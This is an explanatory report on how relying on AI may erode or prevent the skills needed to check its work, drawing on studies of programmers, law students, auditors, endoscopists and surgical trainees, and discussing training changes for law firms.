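A reader who opens a cited case needs enough skill to tell whether the brief misdescribes it. In the economic models of training, juniors gain that skill through routine work, so firms that hand this work to AI eventually run short of people who can check the AI's work. *Deskilling* means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the practice work. A partner with 20 years' experience risks losing the skill, while an associate who has used AI since law school may never gain it. Finding a mistake in someone else's memo is a different skill from writing a good memo, and very few studies test it. Most test what people can do or remember without AI.

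### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a software library new to all of them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research as a fellow there. Half the programmers could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete, correct code for both tasks. After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz without AI on how the library works, reading code, and debugging (working out why code fails).

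The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so roughly three quarters of the programmers without AI would outscore the average programmer with it. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging, the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI draft. Shen and Tamkin say this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

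They also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or confirm their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
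| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people who asked for concepts or explanations averaged 69%, about the same as the people without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more able or curious ones may have asked more questions. A firm that told every junior to ask for explanations could get a smaller benefit than the table suggests.

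The payment may also have affected how much people learned. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could. A junior with a tight time budget has a similar reason to skip the questions. But juniors will need what they learn for their next case, while the programmers may never have used Trio again.

### Students who used AI first

The Minnesota trial, in which half the law students used Gemini to summarize a legal rule, had the opposite result. Once they lost the AI, these students wrote better second memos than the students who had never had it, although Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026) had predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* that they would do worse. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that this advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first memo.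 He concludes that AI helped students understand the rule and that they carried that understanding into the next task.

Midwest Frontier AI notes that students could also consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI had better notes whether or not they understood the law better. A better test of comprehension is the multiple-choice quiz, which students took without notes or AI. Bednar and colleagues found no loss of comprehension on the quiz, but it had only six questions and could easily have missed a modest loss.

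The researchers had also told the students to read the sources, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions. This is much closer to what the high-scoring programmers did than to pasting in an answer. All the students were in their second or third year, so they had already learned to read a case. The trial lasted three hours. Schwarcz still considers long-term skill loss the biggest risk of AI, and he bans his first-year students from using it.

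Trials with longer delays have had conflicting results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without access to AI. Students with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they then took without it, and the gain was still there a week later. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods and gave them a surprise test after 45 days. The ChatGPT users remembered less, as Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*.

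The longer delay might explain the difference, but so might the topic or the way the students used AI. Both trials also tested what students knew rather than whether they could find errors in a draft, and a lawyer who remembers a rule can still miss a sentence that misstates it.

AI can also help people produce work they have not learned to do. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science. The improvement disappeared when the consultants no longer had AI, and Wiles and colleagues compare the effect to wearing an exoskeleton. The consultants had not lost any skill, but a firm that used them this way could sell analysis that nobody on the team could check.

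### Audit work that moved offshore

Before generative AI existed, audit firms were already sending much of the basic work that juniors practised on, such as confirming bank balances and checking investment prices, to service centres, many of them in lower-cost countries. Juniors in the home country then start by reviewing finished work, much like juniors who receive an AI draft. *Offshore Shared Services Center Usage by U.S. Big 4 Audit Engagement Teams* (Sherwood, 2025) found that nearly all audits by the four largest firms used offshore centres, and that the centres' share of audit hours had been rising.

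The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, interviewed 15 leaders and 141 partners at six firms. Some worried that offshore centres were keeping staff from learning basic skills (Going Concern, *Firms Tell the PCAOB There's an Offshoring Brain Drain*). One interviewee said of juniors who no longer test cash balances, "We are going to see the impact of that when they are managers" (Outsource Accelerator, *U.S. audit firms face skills crisis from offshoring*).

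These are senior people's opinions about juniors, and no one tested the juniors. CFO Brew's *Is the accounting shortage behind the drop in audit quality* (2024) reports that interviewees also blamed remote work for weakening the "apprenticeship culture", so even a proven decline in skill would have more than one possible cause. Sherwood compared audits that use the centres more with audits that use them less, which can reveal mistakes in the current work. But the harm that the interviewee predicted would appear years later, in audits run by managers who never did the basic tests.

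Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, tested directly whether preparing work helps people find errors later. Some accounting students prepared the audit tests of a company's investments, while others reviewed the same tests done by someone else. Everyone then reviewed a second company's audit papers, which contained eight planted errors. Five were mechanical, such as a missing signature or an adjustment with the debit and credit reversed. Three were conceptual, such as an investment in the wrong accounting category. Some students worked alone, and others shared a room with a person playing an audit manager, who did not look at their work.

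| Average errors found by 67 students | Mechanical (of 5) | Conceptual (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed first, alone | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Reviewed first, manager in the room | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Prepared first, alone | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Prepared first, manager in the room | 1.14 | 0.50 |

Preparing the work helped students find mechanical errors, but only when the manager was in the room. It made no measurable difference to how well they found conceptual errors, which are more like a misstated holding in a brief. The manager also stayed for the second review, so the students may have tried harder without having learned more. The best group found only about 1.6 of the eight errors on average.

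The experiment gives a reason to doubt that drafting automatically teaches people to find the deeper errors. But one practice task is very different from several years of them, so the result does not show that drafting is useless preparation for review. *Taking on Too Much Too Soon?*, another experiment with novice auditors, found that the type and order of early tasks affected later accuracy. Firms may be able to keep much of the training benefit by choosing carefully which tasks juniors still do.

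Earlier studies that Carrasco cites found that junior auditors catch more mechanical errors than seniors, who catch more than managers. If the same is true in law, a partner who checks an AI draft alone will catch fewer citation errors than the junior who used to do the cite-check, however good the partner's judgement is.

The comparison with offshoring probably understates the problem with AI in one respect, because nobody gains practice when AI does the work. With offshoring, staff in a service centre gain the practice that juniors at home lose, and some of them could become reviewers.

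### Doctors who work with AI and robots

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

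The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But the researchers did not randomly choose which patients to examine without AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop. Budzyń and two co-authors wrote, in reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents, that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and could not settle the question.

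A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Share of patients with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
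|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found that neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. In the final phase, the less experienced doctors saw older patients and more patients with symptoms, which may have affected their result. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. Budzyń and colleagues' best estimate, a 31% drop in the odds of finding an adenoma, is outside that range. A loss that large would be surprising in the Norwegian data, although a smaller one is possible.

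Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might become less attentive while they routinely use AI and recover once they stop. Professional firms are more like the Polish centres, because a partner who checks one brief without AI will probably use it again the same day.

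The Norwegian trial provides less evidence about beginners. Even its less experienced doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase. Japanese researchers also found no loss of detection without AI (*Reply to Henry and East*, 2026), but their study ran for three years, and doctors can improve over that time for other reasons.

None of these studies tested whether doctors noticed the AI system's mistakes. Doctors who use the system still perform the whole examination and see the same images, so they lose less practice than a junior who receives a finished AI draft.

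In robotic surgery, many novices never got the practice they needed. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane observed surgeons and trainees at five hospitals over two years and interviewed people at 13 more. In open surgery, the surgeon needs extra hands, so trainees gradually do more of the operation. With a robot, the surgeon can do nearly everything alone, and trainees mostly watched. Only a minority became competent, by specializing early, rehearsing on their own and operating with little supervision, often against the hospital's rules.

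The robots displaced trainees by making experts productive enough to manage without help. The same happens when a partner writes a brief with AI instead of sending it to an associate. Beane's method can explain how trainees lost practice, but it cannot measure how much skill they lost. The trainees were also learning to perform surgery, not to supervise a machine that worked alone.

### Earlier tools and simulated practice

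Lawyers moved from printed case reports to searchable databases without any obvious collapse in judgement, which is some reassurance about relying on AI. But AI can replace both searching for cases and reading them, while databases replaced only the search. There is also no good measurement of lawyers' judgement before and after databases, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing a skill can be harmless. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, a shift the researchers call skill reallocation. They see a danger only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. Few people need to do long division by hand, because calculators almost never get it wrong. AI drafts are not yet that reliable, so people checking them still need to look up citations and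 judge arguments. If AI becomes reliable enough, losing the skill of looking up citations may do little harm.

AI might also teach checking better than drafting without AI did. The gains in the Minnesota trial and in Contractor and Reyes are consistent with AI being a good tutor for people who use it to understand something, but neither trial tested whether tutored students find more errors in a draft. Carrasco's results suggest that this needs its own test, since practice at producing work made people better at reviewing some errors but not others.

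### Changes to training

Many firms now train lawyers before giving them AI tools, but much of this training is about using the tools safely. K&L Gates and Sullivan & Cromwell both required such training, and both filed false citations. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) reports a randomized study of 164 law students, some of whom received ten minutes of such training before an exam. The study measured how well students used AI in the exam, so it does not show whether training makes anyone better at checking without AI.

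Firms could also have juniors write a draft before they see one from AI. The Minnesota trial offers little evidence that this helps in the short term, since the students who wrote the first memo without AI did worse on the next one. Writing without AI could still build skill over several years, but a three-hour trial cannot show that.

A rule like this is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and record people's screens. Recording associates' screens would be awkward for a law firm, but a partner could ask associates to explain their drafts in person.

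The cost of this practice depends on how the firm charges and how busy it is. Suppose each associate in the invented law firm writes one memo a month without AI, which takes ten hours instead of one. That adds 108 hours a year, or 6% of the 1,800 hours an associate bills. If clients refuse to pay for the extra time and the associate would otherwise be doing billable work, the firm gives up $54,000 a year per associate. When work is slow, the practice costs almost nothing. Firms can therefore schedule it for quiet periods, but then juniors at the busiest firms, who see the most AI drafts, would get the least practice.

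Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulations with AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. The Norwegian results suggest that experienced staff may not need much of this. The case is stronger for juniors, but nobody seems to have published a trial of these measures in a professional firm.

Practice on planted errors would train the skill of checking more directly. Planting them in old briefs is safer than using current ones, since an error that a reviewer misses in a current draft could end up in court. A firm also needs to include misstated holdings and weak reasoning, because if it plants only invented cases, juniors will get better only at finding errors that a database lookup already catches.

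Supervised review has the longest history, and some of the regulator's interviewees wanted more learning in person. Carrasco's experiment gives it limited support, because preparing work helped only when a manager was present. But supervision takes senior staff's time, which firms hope to save by having AI write the draft. Apparently no published figures show that any of these changes has made reviewers in law, consulting or accounting firms better at finding errors in AI drafts.

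The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a study that follows people trained with AI until they become reviewers. A group of firms could randomly assign half their new associates to write first drafts without AI for a year, while the other half use it. Each year after that, researchers could give both groups AI drafts containing ten planted errors, along with the sources needed to check them. If one group found 40% of the errors and the other 50%, the study would need about 80 associates to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if the associates' reviewing skill varied widely. Researchers would also have to follow associates who left for other firms, because those who stayed may be the better reviewers.

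Nobody could yet have finished a study of whether lawyers who trained with AI are worse at checking its drafts once they become partners. Associates who joined firms in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, will become partners in about 2031 if the path takes eight years. Most of them learned to read cases before they had AI, so the first partners who used it throughout law school will come even later.
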